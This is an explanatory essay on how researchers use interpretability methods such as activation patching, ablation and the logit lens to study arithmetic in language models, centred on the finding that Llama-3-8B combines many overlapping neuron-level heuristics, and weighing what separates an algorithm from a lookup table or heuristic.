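# Bags of heuristics and clean algorithms: explaining how neural networks do arithmetic

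## How researchers find and test the parts of a network that do a task

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what computation it carries out. Arithmetic in language models has become one of its standard subjects. A language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and by the end of training it completes "226 - 68 =" with "158", though nobody programmed it to subtract. Researchers who have looked for the method inside large models have mostly found many small overlapping rules whose contributions add up. In small networks trained only on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock face, they have found tidy geometric procedures. Researchers have not yet settled whether these findings conflict or describe one kind of computation at different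 levels of detail, and the answer depends a good deal on what the experiments can detect.

Researchers chose arithmetic because every problem has a known right answer, so they can score how much each part of the network contributes to that answer. Finding out which method a network uses is also informative, because several quite different ones could produce the same answer: borrowing digit by digit, recalling a stored table, or combining rough estimates.

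*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a study of four language models, uses the prompt "226 - 68 =" as its running example. The study focuses mainly on Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta with 32 layers.

### What the model receives

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3-8B has a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the prompt becomes four tokens, "226", "-", "68" and "=", and the answer "158" is a single token too. The token for 226 doesn't show that the number contains two 2s and a 6, so the model has to learn whatever it represents about those digits. It also has to produce all of 158 in one step, so it can't write the units digit first and then work out the others.

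Other models split numbers differently. PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen family use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Token counts from September 2026 in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that two Claude models also group digits in threes from the left. The choice affects accuracy. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added much better when commas forced the grouping to start from the right, so that the chunks of the two numbers lined up. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model with single-digit tokens might work differently from the ones they studied.

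### The residual stream, attention heads and neurons

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, so this prompt has four, and two kinds of component add to them.

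Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each earlier position, takes a weighted mixture of the streams there, and adds a transformed version to the stream at the current position. Information can only travel forwards through the text, so only the "=" position, where the model makes its prediction, can receive the 226, the minus sign and the 68. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues identified a head in layer 16 that copies from the first number, one in layer 15 that copies from the second, and one in layer 2 that copies from the operator (counting layers from zero).

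The other component is the feed-forward or MLP layer, which works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming vector x with a fixed input pattern k and produces a single number, its activation a, which is larger the better the match. The neuron then adds its own fixed output vector v to the stream, scaled by that activation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) write the whole layer this way in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*:

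output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here f is a simple non-linear function. Llama-3-8B computes each activation by multiplying two such responses together, but the sum keeps the same form, with about 14,000 terms per layer. Because the terms are simply added, a researcher can study what one neuron's term does by itself.

### Reading output vectors as votes

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the vector at "=" with each vocabulary token's stored vector e. The result is that token's logit, or score. A final step turns the logits into probabilities, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. For the model to answer correctly, the logit of "158" must be higher than those of "157", "168" and every other token.

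The logit is a dot product with a sum, so it splits into pieces as well. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a neuron's direct contribution to the logit of a token w is

a × (e_w · v)

Suppose that a neuron has activation 2 on this prompt, and that its output vector has a dot product of 0.3 with the vector for "158" and −0.1 with the vector for "131". The neuron then adds 0.6 to the score of 158 and subtracts 0.2 from the score of 131. The dot products are the same for every prompt, so the neuron's effect on these scores changes only with its activation. Applying the model's output step to an internal vector in this way is called the logit lens. Nikankin and colleagues used it to check their finding that individual neurons apply simple numerical rules.

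Such readings are only partly reliable. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for a common theme among the 30 top-scoring tokens of sampled output vectors. In GPT-2, the students could tie about 37% of the tokens to a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. So the lens picks up real structure, but people also see some themes in random vectors. The lens also misses effects that a neuron has only through later layers.

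A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal vectors to test whether the answer is present in the stream in any easily readable form. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position to pick the right answer from 1,000 candidates, and tested it on problems it had not seen. The probes succeeded only at the "=" position, and only from layer 16 onwards. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to the same model on sums of three numbers, and found the right answer clearly among the lens's top three tokens only around layer 24. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect the lens to find the answer later, because a probe can learn to use any direction in the stream while the lens uses only the directions that the model's output step uses.

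Neither method shows that the model uses what the researcher has found. A probe may well recover information that has no influence on the output. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers have to interfere with the network and see what changes.

### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how much worse the network does the task. Zero ablation sets the component's activity to zero. Mean ablation replaces the activity with its average over many prompts, such as all problems with numbers from 0 to 300 and any of the four operators. The average keeps information common to arithmetic prompts, such as that a number should come next, but nothing specific to a problem with 226 and 68. Zero ablation is cruder and can put the network in a state that never arises in normal use, in which case some of the drop in performance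 comes from the unusual state.

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the removed information. Mamidanna and colleagues wanted to show that the early layers of Llama-3-8B do not need to exchange information between positions. They replaced each position's vector with its average over prompts of the same form that had the same token at that position, and the model still answered correctly. They also tried four other ways of cutting the exchange, including averaging over random text, and all four reduced performance to zero. Ablation is also limited because removing a part may do little harm when other parts can do the same job.

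Activation patching tests a component of a network by replacing its activity on one prompt with its activity on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method in three runs. Researchers first run the model on one prompt and save its internal activity. They then run it on a second prompt and record the output. Finally, they repeat the second run but overwrite one component's activity with the saved version. If the output moves towards the first prompt's answer, that component carries information that affects the answer.

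In the running example, Nikankin and colleagues save the activity for "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38, and insert it one component at a time while the model processes "226 - 68 =". They average two relative changes, the rise in the probability of 38 and the fall in the probability of 158:

effect = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is the probability before the patch and P\* the probability after it. If a patch cuts the probability of 158 from 0.90 to 0.45 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003, the term for 38 is 2 and the term for 158 is 1, so the effect is their average, 1.5. The rise in 38's probability contributes more than the halving of 158's, even though 38 is still a very unlikely answer.

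The choice of second prompt matters as much as the formula. Patching from "21 + 17 =" changes both numbers and the operator, so it identifies components that carry any of the three. Patching from "231 - 68 =" would single out components that carry the first number. Some researchers add random noise to the input instead of using a second prompt, but Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods can give very different results. In one test of factual recall, adding noise produced a peak two to five times as high as using a real second prompt did. They recommend using a real second prompt and scoring by the difference between two logits, because probabilities can fail to reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

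### Circuits and faithfulness

Repeating the patch for every component gives a ranking, and the components with large effects are the candidates for the circuit, the subset of the network that carries out the task. The next step is to test the subset as a whole. Researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the model's performance survives. The usual score is faithfulness:

F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

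Here m is a measure of performance, and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. Nikankin and colleagues define m as the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so the full model scores 1.0 whenever it answers correctly. If the empty model scores 0.40 and the circuit alone scores 0.94, then F = (0.94 − 0.40) / (1.0 − 0.40) = 0.90. Subtracting the empty model's score excludes performance that doesn't depend on the circuit.

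Their circuit for Llama-3-8B averages 0.96 over the four operations. It needs six attention heads, together with the MLP layers, to reach 0.98 on subtraction, and twenty heads to reach 0.90 on multiplication. Because m is a ratio of logits, a near miss still scores well, so an average of 0.96 does not mean that the circuit answers 96% of problems correctly. Mamidanna and colleagues use the same word for a stricter measure, the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also gets right.

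Faithfulness scores are less reliable than they seem. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, showed on a well-studied language circuit that the score changes with the type of ablation, and that some reasonable variants give values above 100% or below zero. The score can exceed 100% because the excluded components may include some that hurt performance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *MIB* includes arithmetic among its four tasks, argue that the term covers two aims, finding the parts that help and finding every part that matters, and they score each separately. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports the more troubling result that, of two circuits of equal size, the one with the higher faithfulness score can be worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour on new examples. A high score is good evidence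 that a circuit contains much of what the task needs, but weaker evidence that it is a more accurate account than another circuit.

### The layout of arithmetic circuits

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) were the first to apply these methods to arithmetic in general-purpose language models, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They worked mainly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and asked it questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" in six wordings. They patched the output of every attention and MLP layer at every position, using the effect measure that Nikankin and colleagues later adopted. They found large effects in the first MLP layer at the positions of the two numbers, and at the last position in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20.

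That pattern suggests that attention carries the numbers to the end of the prompt and later MLP layers produce the answer. But changing the numbers usually changes the answer too, so both sites would respond whether they carried the numbers or the answer. To distinguish these cases, Stolfo and colleagues patched between problems with different numbers but the same result, such as "226 - 68 =" and "200 - 42 =", which both give 158. Patching a component that carries the numbers should still have an effect, while patching one that carries the answer should have almost none.

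The late MLP layers at the last position seemed to carry the answer. In GPT-J, their share of the total effect of all MLP layers, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 40.2% with ordinary pairs to 4.4% with pairs whose results matched. Three other models showed the same sharp drop. The profile of the attention layers stayed roughly the same in both conditions, as expected if they carry the numbers in the problem.

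To check whether the late MLP layers are simply active whenever the model is about to output a number, the team had GPT-J retrieve a number stated in the prompt, using questions about how many of some object Paul has. The late layers' share was only 8.7%, and it was 4.2% for factual questions such as capital cities. A small training experiment also links these layers to arithmetic. Pythia 2.8B, another open model, could hardly answer three-number problems and showed little sign of the late MLP site. The site appeared after fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to about 40%.

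Studies of Llama-3-8B have found the same layout in sharper form, so it is not limited to weak models like GPT-J, which got only about 68% of the two-number questions right. Mamidanna and colleagues cut nearly all exchange between positions and let the last position receive information only in layers 15 and 16. On sums of three numbers, the model kept 99.5% of its correct answers. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found that information moves to the last position at the same stage in three-digit addition. The model kept at least 99.9% of its correct answers when all attention was zeroed from layer 17 onward, but lost nearly all of them when the zeroing started one layer earlier.

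The layout depends on the question being a bare calculation. When Mamidanna and colleagues put the same sums into a story about cookies or a line of Python, their cut-down model kept under 1% of the correct additions, though the full model still answered almost perfectly. The route is fairly well established for a prompt like "226 - 68 =", and later work on arithmetic starts from it. By about halfway through Llama-3-8B, the "=" position has received both numbers and the minus sign. Stolfo and colleagues left open how the MLP layers after that point get from 226 and 68 to 158.

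## What separates an algorithm from a heuristic, a lookup table and a memorised answer

Nikankin and colleagues asked whether language models do arithmetic with a robust algorithm or by memorising their training data. They concluded that the models combine many memorised rules of thumb, and so do neither. How informative that conclusion is depends on what "algorithm", "memorising" and "rule of thumb" mean, and these terms overlap more than the question implies.

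A memorised answer is an output that a system stores because it has met that particular problem, just as an adult knows that 7 + 8 is 15 without working it out. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) defines a lookup table as "simply a stored table of values", and it has one entry for each input it covers. A memorised answer works like a single entry in such a table, but it comes from having met the problem before, whereas an engineer could fill a table by calculating every entry.

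A heuristic is a rule that helps find the answer without guaranteeing it. Some heuristics are occasionally wrong. The rule that a number is prime if it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 works for most numbers below 100 but fails for 49. Other heuristics are always right but only narrow down the answer. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even, which rules out half the candidates.

"Algorithm" is the hardest of the four terms to define. Donald Knuth listed five properties, which a University of Washington course page titled *Algorithm* reproduces. A procedure must take an input, produce an output, finish after finitely many steps, define each step precisely, and use only steps that the executing agent can perform. Finding a row in a full table of answers and reading off the result meets all five requirements. Hill's *What an algorithm is* adds control and structure to the requirements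 but treats correctness as a separate issue. People who contrast algorithms with tables or heuristics must therefore mean something more, usually a mixture of several differences of degree.

### Size, order, intermediate results and coverage

The clearest difference between an algorithm and a lookup table is how their descriptions grow with the length of the input. A full table of sums of two n-digit numbers needs 10²ⁿ entries, which is 100 for single digits, a million for three digits and 10⁴⁰ for twenty. The instructions for schoolbook addition stay the same at every length. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, makes the point with a table of every conversation two people could realistically have. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle converse by looking up each reply, but the table's size grows exponentially with the length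 of the conversation and would far exceed the observable universe.

When the range of inputs is small, size is a weaker guide to whether a model has memorised the answers. Only 501,501 additions have both numbers and the answer within Llama-3-8B's single-token range of 0 to 1,000. A model with 8 billion parameters could plausibly store them all.

Schoolbook addition also has an order. It starts at the right-hand column, and each column may produce a carry that the next one needs. Looking up an answer in a table involves no intermediate results. Schoolbook addition does use a small table, the 100 sums of single digits that pupils learn by heart, but it also has a procedure for applying that table to each column in turn.

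A method can resemble an algorithm in other ways without having an algorithm's coverage, meaning the range of inputs for which it gives the right answer. In discussing what it means to know something, Aaronson uses the example of 43 × 37, which one can find quickly by rewriting it as (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1,600 − 9 = 1,591. The trick is exact and has ordered steps and an intermediate result, but it saves work only when the two numbers are equally far from a convenient midpoint. One could reasonably call it a narrow algorithm or a useful heuristic.

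| Method | Description for n-digit numbers | Order of steps | Intermediate results | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook addition | Same rules and 100 small sums for every n | Right to left | Carries | Every pair |
| Full lookup table | 10²ⁿ entries | None | None | Every pair up to the chosen length |
| Memorised answers | One entry per problem met | None | None | Only those problems |
| "Odd plus odd is even" | One rule | None | None | Some pairs, and it only narrows the answer |
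| Addition by remainders | A few small tables, more as n grows | Remainders in any order, then recovery | Remainders | Every pair whose sum is within range |

### Adding 17 and 8 by remainders

Addition by remainders, the last method in the table, shows that an exact method can carry out most of its steps in any order. A residue number system stores a whole number as its remainders after division by several fixed numbers, called moduli, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, each whole number from 0 to 104 has its own combination of remainders, by the Chinese remainder theorem, because 3 × 5 × 7 = 105.

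| | Remainder by 3 | Remainder by 5 | Remainder by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum, wrapped round | 1 | 0 | 4 |

In the first column, 2 + 2 = 4, which wraps round to 1. To turn the remainders (1, 0, 4) back into an ordinary number, one multiplies them by 70, 21 and 15, adds the results, and subtracts 105 as often as needed:

70 × 1 + 21 × 0 + 15 × 4 = 130, and 130 − 105 = 25

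The multipliers work because each leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by its own modulus and 0 when divided by either of the other two. For example, 70 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and is divisible by both 5 and 7.

No carry passes between the columns, so a machine can process them in any order or all at once. It can also look up each column's sum in a table. The tables for 3, 5 and 7 have 9 + 25 + 49 = 83 entries in total, while a single table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 104 would have 11,025. The method is exact for sums below 105. Sums of 105 or more wrap round, so 60 + 50 comes out as 5. Adding 11 to the moduli extends the range to 1,155 numbers. Most people would call this an algorithm, although it consists largely of independent lookups.

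### One recipe for circuits of every size

Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs, offers a more precise way to separate a method from a list of answers. It often works with Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates (not the "circuits" of interpretability). A Boolean circuit with n input wires takes only n-bit inputs, so solving a problem at every input length requires a family of circuits, one for each n. Arora and Barak's textbook draft *Computational Complexity* (2007) describes this as allowing a different "algorithm" for each input size.

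A family of circuits is unrealistically powerful if nothing connects its members. The circuit for inputs of length n can store a table of 2ⁿ bits, one for each possible input. A family can also solve problems that no computer program can solve. Arora and Barak number all programs and ask whether program n outputs 1 when its input is a string of n ones. The circuit for length n needs to store only one bit, the correct answer for program n, even though no program could compute all those bits.

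Complexity theorists exclude such cases by requiring the circuit family to be uniform. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) explains that a program, given n, must be able to construct the circuit for inputs of length n within a set limit on time or memory. On this view, the algorithm is the short program that constructs the circuit for every input length.

In fast addition, the recipe can look very different from any one circuit. Schoolbook addition of two n-digit numbers takes n steps, because a carry may have to travel through every column. Carry lookahead instead works out the carries in parallel. In decimal, a column receives a carry exactly when the digits in some column to its right add up to at least 10 and those in every column in between add up to at least 9. In 357 + 248, the units add up to 15 and the tens to 9, so the hundreds receive a carry and the answer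 is 605.

If gates can take any number of inputs, a circuit can check all such conditions at once, using the same number of layers however long the numbers are. Three-digit addition has six conditions to check and hundred-digit addition has 5,050. A researcher who examined only the three-digit circuit would find six local rules with no order among them, and could easily miss the single sentence that generates the rules at every length.

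### What a fixed number of layers allows

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that, under realistic limits on numerical precision and without written intermediate steps, a transformer can compute only what Boolean circuits of constant depth and moderate size can compute when they include majority gates. Such a network cannot add numbers of unlimited length by handling one column per layer, because it would run out of layers. It could in principle use a parallel method such as carry lookahead, which does not work through the columns from right to left. The absence of a right-to-left sequence inside a network is therefore weak evidence that it has no algorithm for addition.

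Other problems may have no parallel shortcut, though Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists have not yet proved where the limit lies. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to work out the combined result of a series of operations, such as rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote down the running result after each operation solved every length tested, up to 128. When models had to answer at once, they did well only on short series, and accuracy fell sharply as the series grew. Adding layers increased the length at which this drop occurred. A model can also gain steps by reusing its layers. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) describes a small transformer that repeats its layers once for each level of nesting in a logical expression, and proves that it evaluates the expression correctly.

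Unlike a single Boolean circuit, a transformer can process inputs of different lengths with the same weights. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, call a model "fully uniform" when one set of parameters serves every length. But for prompts such as "226 - 68 =", where every number is one token, the input to Llama-3-8B always has the same length. Researchers studying these prompts therefore see only one member of a possible family of circuits. They can still ask whether a short procedure generates the many rules inside that circuit, or whether the list of rules is already the shortest description.

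### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of the 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of course notes from Edinburgh, applies these levels to a cash register. The register computes addition by adding the lowest digits first and carrying, and it runs on wires and transistors.

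The remainder method shows how one network can look like a set of rules at one level and an algorithm at another. Imagine a network with fifteen neurons, one for each possible remainder after division by 3, 5 or 7. Each neuron fires when the sum of the two inputs has its remainder, and adds 1 to the logit of every number from 0 to 104 with that remainder. For 17 + 8, three neurons fire. One raises the logits of numbers that leave 1 after division by 3, another those of multiples of 5, and the third those of numbers that leave 4 after division by 7. Only 25 is raised by all three, while numbers such as 10 and 4 are raised by two.

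Someone who studied the neurons one by one would correctly describe them as fifteen incomplete heuristics whose effects add up, but together these rules also form an exact algorithm. This doesn't mean that every collection of heuristics is an algorithm. If it did, the distinction would be empty, just as it would be if anything could be called a bag of heuristics. The fifteen rules follow from one short recipe that also explains why they always single out the right answer. A set of overlapping rules with accidental gaps might have no such recipe.

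Marr's scheme does not fit neural networks perfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels, including one for an algorithm committed to particular mechanisms, and adding remainders by means of neuron votes would fit there. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without interpreting what the internal vectors represent, the only "algorithm" a researcher can name is the network's whole calculation from input to output. That description applies to any network and explains little. The levels are still useful for comparing networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), for example, argues that networks with different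 circuits can share a solution at a more abstract level.

### Whether errors rule out an algorithm

Llama-3-8B gets some arithmetic problems wrong. Nikankin and colleagues contrast this with "the theoretical robustness of a genuine algorithmic approach", although they rest their case mainly on what they found in the neurons. Taken alone, the argument from errors runs as follows:

1. An algorithm for addition gives the right answer for every pair of numbers in its range.
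2. A system that runs an algorithm always produces the output that the algorithm specifies.
3. The model gives wrong answers for some pairs in that range.
4. Therefore the model does not run an algorithm for addition.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise includes correctness in the definition of an algorithm. Hill's definition doesn't, but including it is natural for addition. The third can be checked by observation, as long as the right range is used. For example, the remainder method's failure on 60 + 50 is not evidence against its being an algorithm for sums below 105.

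The second premise is false of real systems. Suppose a pupil who adds column by column makes a slip in 1% of columns. They will get about 97% of three-column sums right, but only about 82% of twenty-column sums, even though they use the same method for both. A trained network can be inaccurate in a similar way, except that its faults lie in its weights. For example, a neuron may respond too weakly to certain numbers, and the model will then make the same mistake whenever those numbers appear.

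The pattern of errors is more informative than the fact that they occur. A pupil who forgets a carry gives an answer that is too small by 10, 100 or another power of ten. In the fifteen-neuron network, a fault that gives the wrong remainder on division by 3 changes 25 to 60 or 95, because it can only shift the answer by multiples of 35. Errors caused by missing entries in a table of memorised answers need not follow any such pattern.

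One could describe almost any unreliable system as a noisy version of an exact one, so the description is informative only if it predicts which mistakes will occur or which repairs will remove them. Nikankin and colleagues trace Llama-3-8B's errors mainly to weak total support for the right answer, rather than to a shortage of relevant rules. A noisy version of an exact voting scheme could fail in that way, but so could a collection of rules with no common procedure behind them.

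## Neurons that each apply one numerical rule

Nikankin and colleagues searched individual neurons in the later MLP layers for the step that turns 226 and 68 into 158. They studied Llama-3-8B, the larger Llama-3-70B, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and gave none of them extra training on arithmetic. The problems covered the four basic operations on whole numbers from 0 to 300, with division ignoring any remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 gives 11.

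Llama-3-8B correctly answered 97% of the additions, 96% of the subtractions, 84% of the multiplications and 92% of the divisions. The older models did much worse, with Pythia-6.9B correctly answering 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions, and GPT-J 23% and 9%. To find the relevant components, the team used only problems that the model had answered correctly, so their account mainly describes how the models reach correct answers.

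### Narrowing the circuit to single neurons

The circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 still contained whole MLP layers, each with about 14,000 neurons in Llama-3-8B. The team therefore patched one neuron at a time at the "=" position and ranked the neurons in each layer by their effect. Only a few had a large effect. When the team kept the top 200 neurons in each of 16 later layers, about 1.5% of the total, and set the rest to their average activity, faithfulness stayed high.

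That leaves 3,200 neurons for each operation. On average, the neurons shared by two operations make up only 54% of their combined set, so Nikankin and colleagues treat Llama-3-8B as having four arithmetic circuits at this level of detail.

Some neurons in the first MLP layer also matter, at the positions of the numbers. One responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. They add facts about a number to its residual stream before the attention heads copy them to the "=" position. This is how the model can represent the digits of 226, which its single token doesn't show.

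### What the neurons respond to and what they add

The team plotted each later neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, to see what the neuron responds to. Many grids had patterns that a person could name. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Its output vector raises the scores of the tokens in that range.

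Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron a direct heuristic. Its activation depends on both numbers, and its output vector promotes answers that fit the rule. Another example, from multiplication, is a neuron in layer 30 that responds to multiples of 13. The ten number tokens it promotes most, including 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13.

An indirect heuristic responds to just one of the numbers. For example, a subtraction neuron in layer 16 fires when the second number contains an 8 in a particular place. The tokens at the top of its list include 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection with the rule, unsurprisingly, because one digit of one number does little to determine the answer. The team thinks that indirect neurons supply information to neurons in later layers, which the logit lens can't show directly.

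From the activation patterns they drew up five types of rule:

| Type of rule | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | Answer between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a given remainder | Answer divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has given digits in given places | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
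| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, such neurons promote 0 |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | Answer is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

### Matching a neuron to a rule

An automatic procedure then compared every important neuron with every candidate rule. It first lists the problems that satisfy the rule; call their number k. It then finds the k problems on which the neuron is most active. For a direct heuristic, it first multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer, so the ranking reflects how much the neuron helps. The score is the overlap between the two lists:

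score = (number of problems on both lists) / k

A neuron counts as implementing a rule if its score for that rule is at least 0.6. For example, with numbers from 0 to 300, there are 45,451 subtractions with an answer of zero or more, and 4,216 of them have an answer between 150 and 180. A neuron matches the rule for that range if at least 2,530 of the 4,216 problems that activate it most strongly have answers in the range. A neuron can match several rules, and by this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one.

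The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same threshold is strict for some rules and lenient for others. A neuron that ranked problems at random would score about 0.09 on the rule "between 150 and 180", but about 0.50 on "the answer is even", since half of the problems satisfy it. The procedure also tries many rules, including 83 remainder rules for each number and for the answer. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent labels to check against, so they chose the 0.6 threshold by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand.

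The labels are also approximate. One addition neuron matched "answer between 240 and 270", "answer between 250 and 300" and "5 in the tens place", although its top ten tokens are exactly the numbers from 250 to 259. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the rule types and that the model may use other kinds of abstraction. Neurons that matched no rule had patterns that nobody could readily name. Different labels, such as positions on circles of various periods, might describe many of the same neurons equally well.

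### How overlapping rules produce 158

A handful of loose rules can be enough to identify a single answer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that four rules apply to the answer of 226 − 68. The rule "between 150 and 180" leaves 31 possible numbers. Adding "even" leaves 16, and adding "ends in 8" leaves 158, 168 and 178. Adding "between 150 and 160" leaves only 158.

In Llama-3-8B, each neuron adds to the logits of the answers that fit its rule, rather than crossing out the others. The model picks the answer with the highest total. The next table shows this for the same four rules, with invented weights.

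| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | 150 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 168 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 156 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 157 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 258 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

The lead of 1.0 makes 158 about 2.7 times as probable as 168. Without the "even" rule, 158 still wins, by 3.5 to 2.5. Without the "ends in 8" rule, it ties with the other even numbers from 150 to 160. Adding scores also lets the other rules outweigh a faulty one, whereas a faulty filter would eliminate the right answer permanently. But a large enough error still changes the answer. If a neuron for "165 to 175" fired by mistake and added 1.2 to the score for 168, then 168 would win by 4.2 to 4.0.

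Nikankin and colleagues call the full collection a bag of heuristics because the rules contribute in no particular order and no single rule determines the answer.

### Removing the rules

To test whether the model relies on these rules, the team zeroed the activations of all the neurons that matched a rule, one rule at a time. They then compared the model's accuracy on 100 problems that satisfied the rule with its accuracy on 100 that didn't. For most rules, accuracy fell further on the problems that satisfied the rule. On those problems, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

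The model still got about two thirds of these problems right, for two reasons. Some neurons don't fire on problems that fit their rule, so removing them has no effect there. Each problem also fits many other rules, which still support the right answer, so the drop in accuracy from removing one rule can understate how much it normally contributes.

In a second experiment, the team removed the neurons for several rules at once. For each problem, they used the two numbers and the right answer to work out which rules applied, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to rules that did not apply. This happened in all four models, and the effect was stronger in the two Llama models than in the older ones.

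These results are good evidence that different neurons support different answers, but weaker evidence for the particular rules in the list. For rules about the answer, the matching procedure already takes into account how strongly a neuron promotes the right token. So removing neurons that promote 158 should damage the answer to 226 − 68 whether or not "between 150 and 180" is the best description of what they do.

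### Errors and training history

Nikankin and colleagues attribute Llama-3-8B's mistakes to weak support for the right answer rather than a shortage of rules. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but slightly lower total support for the right answer.

The difference in support was small, and the comparison included only support for the right answer. In a system that adds scores, support for rival answers matters just as much. In the constructed example, the system makes an error when the score for 168 rises by 1.2, even though the score for 158 doesn't fall. Measuring the gap in support between the right answer and its closest rival would probably explain more of the errors.

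Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the rules had replaced some earlier method. They examined copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had published, taken every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that remained in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage. On the project's web page, they conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

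For Pythia-6.9B that conclusion is reasonable, at least from step 23,000 onwards. But Pythia is a poor model for studying how good arithmetic develops, because its best result was 75% on division, where half of the problems have the answer 0. We can't tell from its checkpoints whether a model that reaches 97% on addition develops the same way.

### Why the authors reject both an algorithm and memorisation

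Each neuron covers many problems, which is evidence against memorised answers. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 responds to thousands of subtractions, so it isn't a stored answer to any of them. According to Nikankin and colleagues, the model has memorised the rules instead. These rules don't appear to form an algorithm, because they seem unrelated to one another and work in no fixed order, and the model still makes errors.

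The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. The fifteen remainder neurons described earlier form an exact algorithm even though they also work in no fixed order. Sorting neurons into types also can't show whether a short procedure generates all the rules.

The account also leaves part of the calculation unexplained. A neuron that fires when an answer ends in 8, as in 226 − 68, has to respond to the final 6 and 8 together, because neither digit alone determines the answer's last digit. Nikankin and colleagues map when such neurons fire and suggest that they build on simpler features from earlier layers, but they don't trace how a neuron's input weights combine the two numbers, which is where much of the subtraction takes place.

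### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

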